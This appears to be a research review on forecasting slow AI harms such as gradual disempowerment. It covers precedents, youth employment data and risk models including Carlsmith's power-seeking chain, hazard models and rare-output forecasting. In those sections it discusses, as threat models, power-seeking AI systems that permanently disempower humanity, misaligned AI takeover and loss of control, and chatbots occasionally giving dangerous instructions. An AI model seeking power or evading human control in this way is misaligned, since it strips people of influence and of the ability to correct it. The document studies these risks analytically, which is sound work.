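*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) matches six types of AI risk with historical precedents. Two of the precedents, the 2001 anthrax letters and the Stuxnet computer worm, were deliberate attacks. The other four more closely resemble slow harms, though the paper's only precedent for gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash.

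| Precedent | Chin's use of it | What matches a slow AI harm | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Gradual loss of control | Markets adopted automated trading over years, and interacting algorithms then erased almost $1 trillion in value within minutes | Prices rebounded in less than half an hour, and people kept control of the markets |
| Military coup in Chile, 1973 | Sudden loss of control | The loss of democracy was hard to reverse, and 17 years of dictatorship followed | Officers planned it in secret and carried it out quickly |
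| Damage to the ozone layer | Environmental harm | Countless ordinary purchases added up to a harm that nobody intended | The damage didn't weaken governments' power to ban the chemicals |
| Cold War | Geopolitical harm | Rivalry pushed states into choices they might otherwise have avoided | Both sides still depended on their own workers and soldiers |

The Flash Crash fits Kasirzadeh's hypothesis better than Kulveit's, because a small trigger set off a failure in a system that had changed slowly. But the market recovered quickly, while both hypotheses concern losses that people can't reverse.

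The response to ozone depletion is the most encouraging precedent. Scientists warned about ozone-depleting chemicals in 1974, governments signed a treaty in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. Fifteen years was fast enough because ozone loss did not reduce society's ability to respond. Gradual disempowerment would damage that ability, perhaps even as the evidence of harm improved.

Kasirzadeh also compares accumulating AI harms to greenhouse gases, which build up from emissions that are each too small to matter. Scientists can add up tonnes of carbon dioxide and measure the total in the air, but lost jobs, convincing fakes and surveillance have no common unit, so it is much harder to say how much these harms have built up.

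Forecasters can learn about only one part of the process from each of these cases. Industrialisation shows how competition spreads a technology, and rentier states show how revenue affects a government's behaviour. No past case shows what happens when people stop being necessary to the economy, culture and the state at the same time.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to have large effects, as electricity and the internet did, but over decades, because developers have to turn new methods into useful products and organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and the work around them, which took decades.

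Adoption should be slowest where mistakes are dangerous and regulation is strict. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will stay in control, many jobs will consist of supervising AI, and societies will have time to adapt. They accept that AI could still increase inequality or concentrate power, as other technologies have.

Some early evidence supports them. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that linked surveys of AI use to official employment records. The study found little effect on earnings or hours worked two years after ChatGPT's release. AI tools can evidently spread much faster than their effects on work.

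Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on fast adoption, though, because slow adoption only delays disempowerment unless people use the extra time to protect their influence. A government that depends a little less on its citizens each year has less and less reason to protect them. Competition could also shorten the delay, since firms that reorganise slowly may lose to new ones built around AI. The comparison with electricity has the same weakness as the one with industrialisation, because an electric motor can't take over the factory owner's decisions.

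The two sides disagree most about whether supervising AI will remain valuable work. If people catch errors that AI misses, employers will keep paying them and they will keep some bargaining power. But if AI can check AI more cheaply and accurately, the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect will only postpone the loss of that power. Researchers could track this by recording how often human supervisors change an AI's decisions and whether the changes improve the results. Supervisors who rarely improve the results are unlikely to keep their jobs in a competitive market unless the law requires human supervision.

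### An early signal from young workers

Youth employment in the United States shows how hard it is to interpret an early signal. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyses monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million employees at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It ranks occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of their tasks AI could take over.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in other occupations grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign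 of widespread job losses across the economy.

The 19% is the employment gap between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs lost. Suppose each group of occupations employs 100 young people, and ten in the exposed group choose less exposed work instead. Employment becomes 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, although nobody is out of work. A large gap can therefore open with little or no rise in graduate unemployment. In the ADP data, the total number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, while every older group grew, by up to 11%.

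Several details point to AI as a cause. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where people mostly use AI to assist their work. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and the United Kingdom.

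Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list reasons for doubt. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. They don't claim that AI caused the gap.

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates instead. That explanation has weakened, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, so they may prefer experienced applicants.

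Lambert and Schindler tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted a similar fall in the share of new hires going to junior workers when considered separately. When the analysis included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Temple University (2026) describes a study by the economist Joshua Mask that found a similar pattern in pay. New workers in occupations suited to remote work earned less, while AI exposure had no consistent negative effect.

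The timing also suggests that remote work caused at least the early decline. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share of hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out.

The two causes are hard to separate because they affect largely the same office jobs. Lambert and Schindler found a correlation of 0.77 between the two kinds of exposure. In a regression on just these two measures, that correlation makes the standard error of each effect about 1.6 times as large as if they were unrelated (1/√(1 − 0.77²)). The larger standard errors alone don't explain why the AI effect shrinks and the other doesn't. Lambert and Schindler also calculated that errors in measuring AI exposure would have to be implausibly large to produce their result.

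The studies may both be right. Lambert and Schindler study the balance between junior and senior hires up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young employees up to June 2026 and still find a gap after controlling for remote work. Remote work could have started the decline, with AI adding to it later. Some comparisons would help to separate the two:

| Comparison | If AI is the main cause | If remote work is the main cause |
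|---|---|---|
| Jobs where AI automates tasks, compared with equally remote jobs where it assists | Young people's employment falls more where AI automates | It falls about equally in both |
| Firms that adopted remote work early, compared with similar firms that didn't | Little difference in junior hiring | Junior hiring falls more at the early adopters |
| AI-exposed jobs that people must do on site | Junior hiring falls | Little change |
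| Firms that bring all their staff back to the office | Junior hiring stays low | Junior hiring recovers |

Existing evidence on the first two comparisons conflicts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the declines were concentrated where AI automates tasks, though their comparison wasn't limited to equally remote jobs. Lambert and Schindler found that firms and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. The last two comparisons would be especially useful because they separate jobs and firms that the exposure scores group together.

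The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* calls for detailed data on which workplaces use AI. Even with such data, comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't could mislead, because firms that adopt AI may already have been planning to hire fewer people. A large employer could avoid this by giving AI tools to randomly chosen teams first, then comparing how many beginners each team hires over the next few years.

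If AI turns out to be the main cause of the fall in junior hiring, that would confirm only an early step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that AI replaces some human work. But Lambert and Schindler warn that a lasting fall in junior hiring reduces the future supply of experienced workers, whatever the cause. An employer that stops training beginners today may not notice the shortage for ten years, and it would then take another ten to train equally experienced workers.

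## How are the odds of slow AI harms calculated?

Employment records can show whether AI is replacing junior workers, but not how likely people are to eventually lose control of their economy or government. To estimate that probability, researchers have borrowed methods from engineering, insurance and economics. Nearly all of these methods were designed for sudden disasters or deliberate attacks, so applying them to slow harms requires changing the methods themselves as well as the numbers put into them.

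### Multiplying the steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) split one route to catastrophe into six steps. The route involves AI systems that can plan, understand their own situation and outperform people at important tasks. He gave each step a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
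| By 2070, people can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

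Carlsmith called the numbers subjective and unstable, and thought he might add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit all six steps. He circulated the report in 2021 and had raised his estimate above 10% by May 2022. Raising both of the 40% steps to 57% would double the result. Lowering every step by ten percentage points would bring the product to 1.6%, while raising every step by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, would bring it to 13%.

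Critics say multiplying a long chain of probabilities tends to give an answer that is too low. In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who survives the early stages has strengths that also help in the later ones, so the later probabilities should have been well above 50%.

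Forecasters can make the same mistake with Carlsmith's steps. If power-seeking systems have already done great damage, safeguards are probably weak, and a forecaster has to estimate the fifth step for that world, not an average one. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the right answer if each one is correct, but people find it hard to imagine that each step has already happened. They also tend to overlook other routes to the same outcome.

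Slow harms don't fit this chain of premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises as separate claims, one of which is that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, so the 5% estimate excludes it.

A forecaster could write a new chain in which AI does most paid work, governments stop depending on their citizens, and people fail to reverse the change. But these steps are matters of degree, so it is unclear whether the first has happened if AI does 60% of paid work instead of 90%. The steps also affect each other in both directions, because a government that depends less on its citizens has less reason to limit automation.

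### Scenarios and networks

In their September 2026 report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues compare two newer methods. In one, scenario-based estimation, analysts choose a specific kind of attack and estimate how often people attempt it, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The analysts use past records to estimate the damage without AI, then ask experts how much AI changes each number.

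Suppose criminals attempt an attack ten times a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $20 million of damage with each success. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15 and the success rate to 8%, the expected loss becomes $24 million, so AI adds $14 million a year. In practice, analysts use a range of values for each number and run the calculation many times with random draws from those ranges.

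A slow harm doesn't consist of separate attempts that researchers can count, and it is hard to say what would have happened without AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that this baseline is becoming harder to establish even for cyberattacks, because attackers are starting to use AI in ways that outsiders can't easily see. Once most schools, employers and ministries use AI, researchers will have few comparable institutions without it.

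The other method uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to their effects. Each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes' values. Evidence about one variable then changes the probabilities of the others. The tables grow quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

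The arrows in a standard network can't form a loop, which is a serious limitation for modeling slow harms. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, automation weakens workers' bargaining power, which makes them less able to resist further automation. An analyst can represent this loop by giving each variable a separate copy for each year, so that automation in 2030 affects bargaining power in 2031, which affects automation in 2032.

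The number of probabilities needed grows quickly. If three yes-or-no variables each depend on all three from the year before, each yearly step needs 24 probabilities. If the relationships also change each year as AI improves, a 40-year forecast needs 960, and forecasters could estimate very few of them from data.

Jackson and colleagues focus on misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on some forms of loss of control. They leave out questions specific to job losses, though they expect some of the same problems there. Even within this scope, analysts can model only some scenarios. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods may therefore give a lower bound on the total risk.

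Nobody can check the final probabilities against events either, the way insurers can check a flood model against flood records. The AI catastrophes in these models haven't happened, and the models exist to help prevent them. Participants suggested testing individual parts of a model instead. For example, a randomised trial can measure how much AI helps novices with a hacking task, and analysts can compare the result with the number in their model. A randomised trial of AI's effect on junior hiring would test one step in a model of a slow harm.

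### Catastrophes priced by underwriters

Nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, would then estimate each story's probability and cost. The writers would combine and publish the estimates, then write a new story and repeat the process.

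In 2024, the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist gets a recipe for a nerve agent from an AI system and spreads the poison through the New York subway.

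To get the expected loss, the group multiplies each story's yearly probability by its cost and adds the results. Suppose the underwriters give one story a 1-in-200 chance and a cost of $100 billion, and another a 1-in-1,000 chance and a cost of $2 trillion. The expected loss is $0.5 billion plus $2 billion, or $2.5 billion a year, whereas an estimate based only on past AI catastrophes would be zero.

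Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that underwriters can't check their estimates against a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The paper's mathematics allows for errors in the estimated costs but assumes these errors average zero. If all the underwriters make the same mistake, adding more stories won't remove it.

The method also deliberately leaves out slow harms. In its underlying model,

outcome after t years = αt + σw(t) − sudden losses

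Here α is a steady trend, and σw(t) is small random movements. The underwriters estimate only the sudden losses, and Carpenter and colleagues write that they ignore the slowly changing parts "by intention and assumption". If a measure of people's influence fell by half a percentage point every year, it would fall 20 points in 40 years entirely through αt, and the underwriters' estimate would not change.

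In the model, the probability of a sudden catastrophe also doesn't depend on earlier events. This conflicts with Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which earlier damage makes the next shock harder to survive. But the method could help test how seriously experts take that hypothesis. Underwriters could price the same cyberattack twice, once for today's society and once for the weakened society in Kasirzadeh's story set in 2040. The difference between the prices would be their estimate of how much the accumulated damage matters.

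### Adding up a hazard over time

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time. A hazard of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12 after a year. The probability of a catastrophe during the year is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

or about 11%.

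In this model, the danger has two sources. State hazard comes from having an AI of a given ability in the world, and it builds up for as long as the AI is there. Step hazard comes from developing a more capable AI, and depends on how far its abilities advance but not on how fast. Safety research reduces both:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

S measures safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard.

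Slower development is therefore not automatically safer. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard. In one of Gan's examples, limits on research stretch an 18-month period of rapid progress to 30 months, which raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research is useless. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that slow adoption is not automatically safer either.

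Gan takes the most important numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the project's example, AI advances in 18 months from fully automating software engineering to beating top experts at almost every mental task. The chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI during that time is 75% at full speed, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. It falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan calls both figures judgements, not estimates. Because Gan fits the model to them, its results show what follows from the figures but provide no separate evidence that they are right.

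A hazard model could suit slow harms better than a chain of steps, because the danger can grow from year to year. Commitment is the point after which people can't regain their influence. If its yearly hazard rises steadily from zero to 2% over 40 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.4, which gives a 33% chance of commitment in that time. The chance in the first ten years is only 2.5%, so ten safe years would be very weak evidence against the forecast.

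### A rare failure that researchers can measure

Forecasters can do much better when an event can be repeated many times. A chatbot may refuse to give dangerous instructions in every test and still give them once in a million conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory to forecast such failures from small tests. They estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each test question, even if the chatbot never gives one during the test. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest questions to the riskiest one in a much larger set.

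Let p be the probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest question in a set. If the tail has the shape that Jones and colleagues assume, −ln p shrinks by about the same factor each time the set becomes ten times larger. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

| Number of questions | −ln p | Probability p for the riskiest question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
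| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

A company that tested 1,000 questions would probably see no harmful answers. It could still forecast that users asking 100,000 questions would find one that produces a harmful answer about once in every 60 attempts.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. In their wider tests, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the questions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a way to estimate each question's probability with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it also extrapolates to untested questions.

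Jones and colleagues assume that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, and they checked their forecasts only on question sets up to a thousand times larger than the test set. For a slow harm, the AI systems, their users and the surrounding institutions would all change over decades, and researchers can't rerun a society 900 times to find its riskiest histories.

### Do these methods form an ensemble?

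Participants in the 2026 workshop increasingly agreed that the field will need several risk models. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing them, as climate scientists do with theirs. Researchers could be more confident in a result shared by models with different assumptions, and could trace disagreements to the assumptions that matter most. Even if two models disagreed about the total damage, they might rank precautions in the same order, which could be enough for a government deciding which ones to take.

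The comparison with climate science is weaker than it sounds because the AI methods don't calculate the same thing as one another. The CMIP6 teams ran the same experiments, reported the same quantities and relied on the same physical laws.

| Method | What it calculates | What researchers built it for | What slow harms would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied steps | Chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 | Power-seeking AI | Steps that can happen partly and influence each other |
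| Scenario-based estimates | Expected yearly damage | Mainly cyberattacks | A measure of gradual loss, and a baseline without AI |
| Bayesian networks | Chance of crossing a risk threshold | AI-assisted cyberattacks | A copy of each variable for every year |
| Priced stories | Expected loss from imagined events | Sudden catastrophes | An estimate of the trend |
| Hazard model | Chance of losing control of AI | About 18 months of rapid progress | A hazard of commitment over decades |

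Nobody can sensibly average a yearly loss in dollars with a probability of extinction. Jackson and colleagues mention Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that predict better. Weather forecasters can measure predictive skill every day, but there are no outcomes against which to score forecasts of AI catastrophes, so choosing the weights would require another judgement.

The methods also share inputs. All of them depend heavily on expert opinion, and the hazard model's key probabilities come from one group. Several people who wrote the workshop report also helped to develop one of the two methods it compares. Some analysts now ask AI systems to play the part of experts. Systems trained on similar text may make similar errors, and may repeat published estimates that an analyst then mistakes for independent support.

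Published probabilities also describe different events. The AI Futures Project's 75% is the chance of losing control during a period of full-speed progress. Gan also cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

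One person could give several of these answers without contradicting herself. Suppose she sees a 60% chance of full-speed progress of this kind by 2100, a 75% chance that people would then lose control, and a 10% chance that losing control would lead to extinction by 2100. Her probability of extinction by this route is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.1, or 4.5%, which is close to the AI specialists' figure. To reach the superforecasters' 0.38%, she would have to change at least one of these estimates substantially.

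### Combining 1%, 11% and 75%

Even if several models described the same event, researchers would still have to choose how to combine them. Suppose three models give cumulative hazards of 0.01, 0.12 and 1.386 for the same period, which correspond to catastrophe probabilities of 1%, 11% and 75%.

| Rule | Combined probability | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average the hazards | 40% | Society spends a third of the period under each hazard |
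| Average the probabilities | 29% | One model is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one |
| Average the log-odds | 14% | Each model's odds are equally good evidence, however extreme they are |
| Take the median | 11% | The middle model is the best guide, however far away the others are |

A forecaster who averages the models' probabilities can learn from a period without a catastrophe. Such a period had a 99% chance under the safest model but only a 25% chance under the most dangerous one. Her confidence in the most dangerous model should therefore fall from 33% to 12%. Her probability of a catastrophe in another similar period falls from 29% to 14%, although no model has changed.

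For a slow harm, a forecaster may not be able to learn from a calm period which model is right. If the harm can become unavoidable without anyone noticing, a calm period is nearly as likely under the dangerous model as under the safe one.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can usually base a probability on the frequency of similar events or on a well-tested theory, but neither exists for AI catastrophes, so the estimates are personal judgements expressed as numbers. A good record of forecasting elections doesn't show that someone can forecast extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should not impose costly restrictions on people for reasons those people could reasonably reject.

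The calculations give this criticism considerable support. Carlsmith's product grows eightfold if the probability of each step rises from ten points below his estimate to ten points above it. Gan's results start from a 75% risk, which many other forecasters would consider far too high.

A common reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway, as they do for planners who use storylines. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and would certainly prevent a possible catastrophe costing $100 billion. A government that cares only about expected costs and rejects the rule is treating the chance of catastrophe as below 1%.

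The reply correctly shows that the government has to decide whether the probability is above or below a threshold, but it doesn't make the estimates more reliable. If the catastrophe would cost $200 billion, the threshold is 0.5%, and the estimates from all three models in the example are above it, which favors the rule. If the catastrophe would cost $5 billion, the threshold is 20%, and only one model's estimate is above it. The decision then depends on how the estimates are combined, because one method gives 29% and another gives 14%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is most convincing in cases like this, where the decision depends on a choice that no evidence can settle.

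### Which climate methods transfer

The methods that transfer most easily are those that need neither a simulation of society nor a long record of it.

| Climate method | Use for slow AI harms | Data it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement with scoring | Possible now | Related questions with answers that analysts know or will soon know |
| Correction for a wrong model | Possible now | Rough error rates for similar arguments |
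| Extreme value theory | Possible now for an AI system's rare outputs | Many questions like those that users will ask |
| Hindcasts | Possible for parts of the process | Decades of records on automation, wages, taxes and political rights in many countries |
| Multi-model ensembles | Possible if researchers agree on a common experiment | Separately built models that use the same scenario and report the same outcome |
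| Early warning signs | Doubtful | Long, frequent and consistent measurements, and evidence that a tipping point exists |
| Observational constraints | Not yet possible | Many models that simulate both something measurable today and the future harm |
| Rare-event algorithms | Not yet possible | A credible simulation of society that researchers can run many times |

To score expert judgement, analysts could ask experts what share of tax appeals AI will decide next year, or how many junior accountants large firms will hire. As with the Atlantic, experts who answer such questions well may be no better than others at forecasting what happens decades later.

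Teams could run a common experiment with little new data. For example, every team could assume that AI can do half of all office tasks by 2035 and 90% by 2045, then estimate the chance that labour's share of US GDP falls below 40% by 2060. Any remaining disagreement would be about the same event, though a falling labour share is only one part of disempowerment.

Hindcasts could expose some of the errors. Researchers could give a model only the data available in 1980, use it to predict how computers would affect wages and employment in twenty countries by 2020, and compare the predictions with the records. Very inaccurate predictions would be a reason to trust the model less about the effects of AI. Even a model that passed the test might still be wrong about a period when people have few tasks left to move to.
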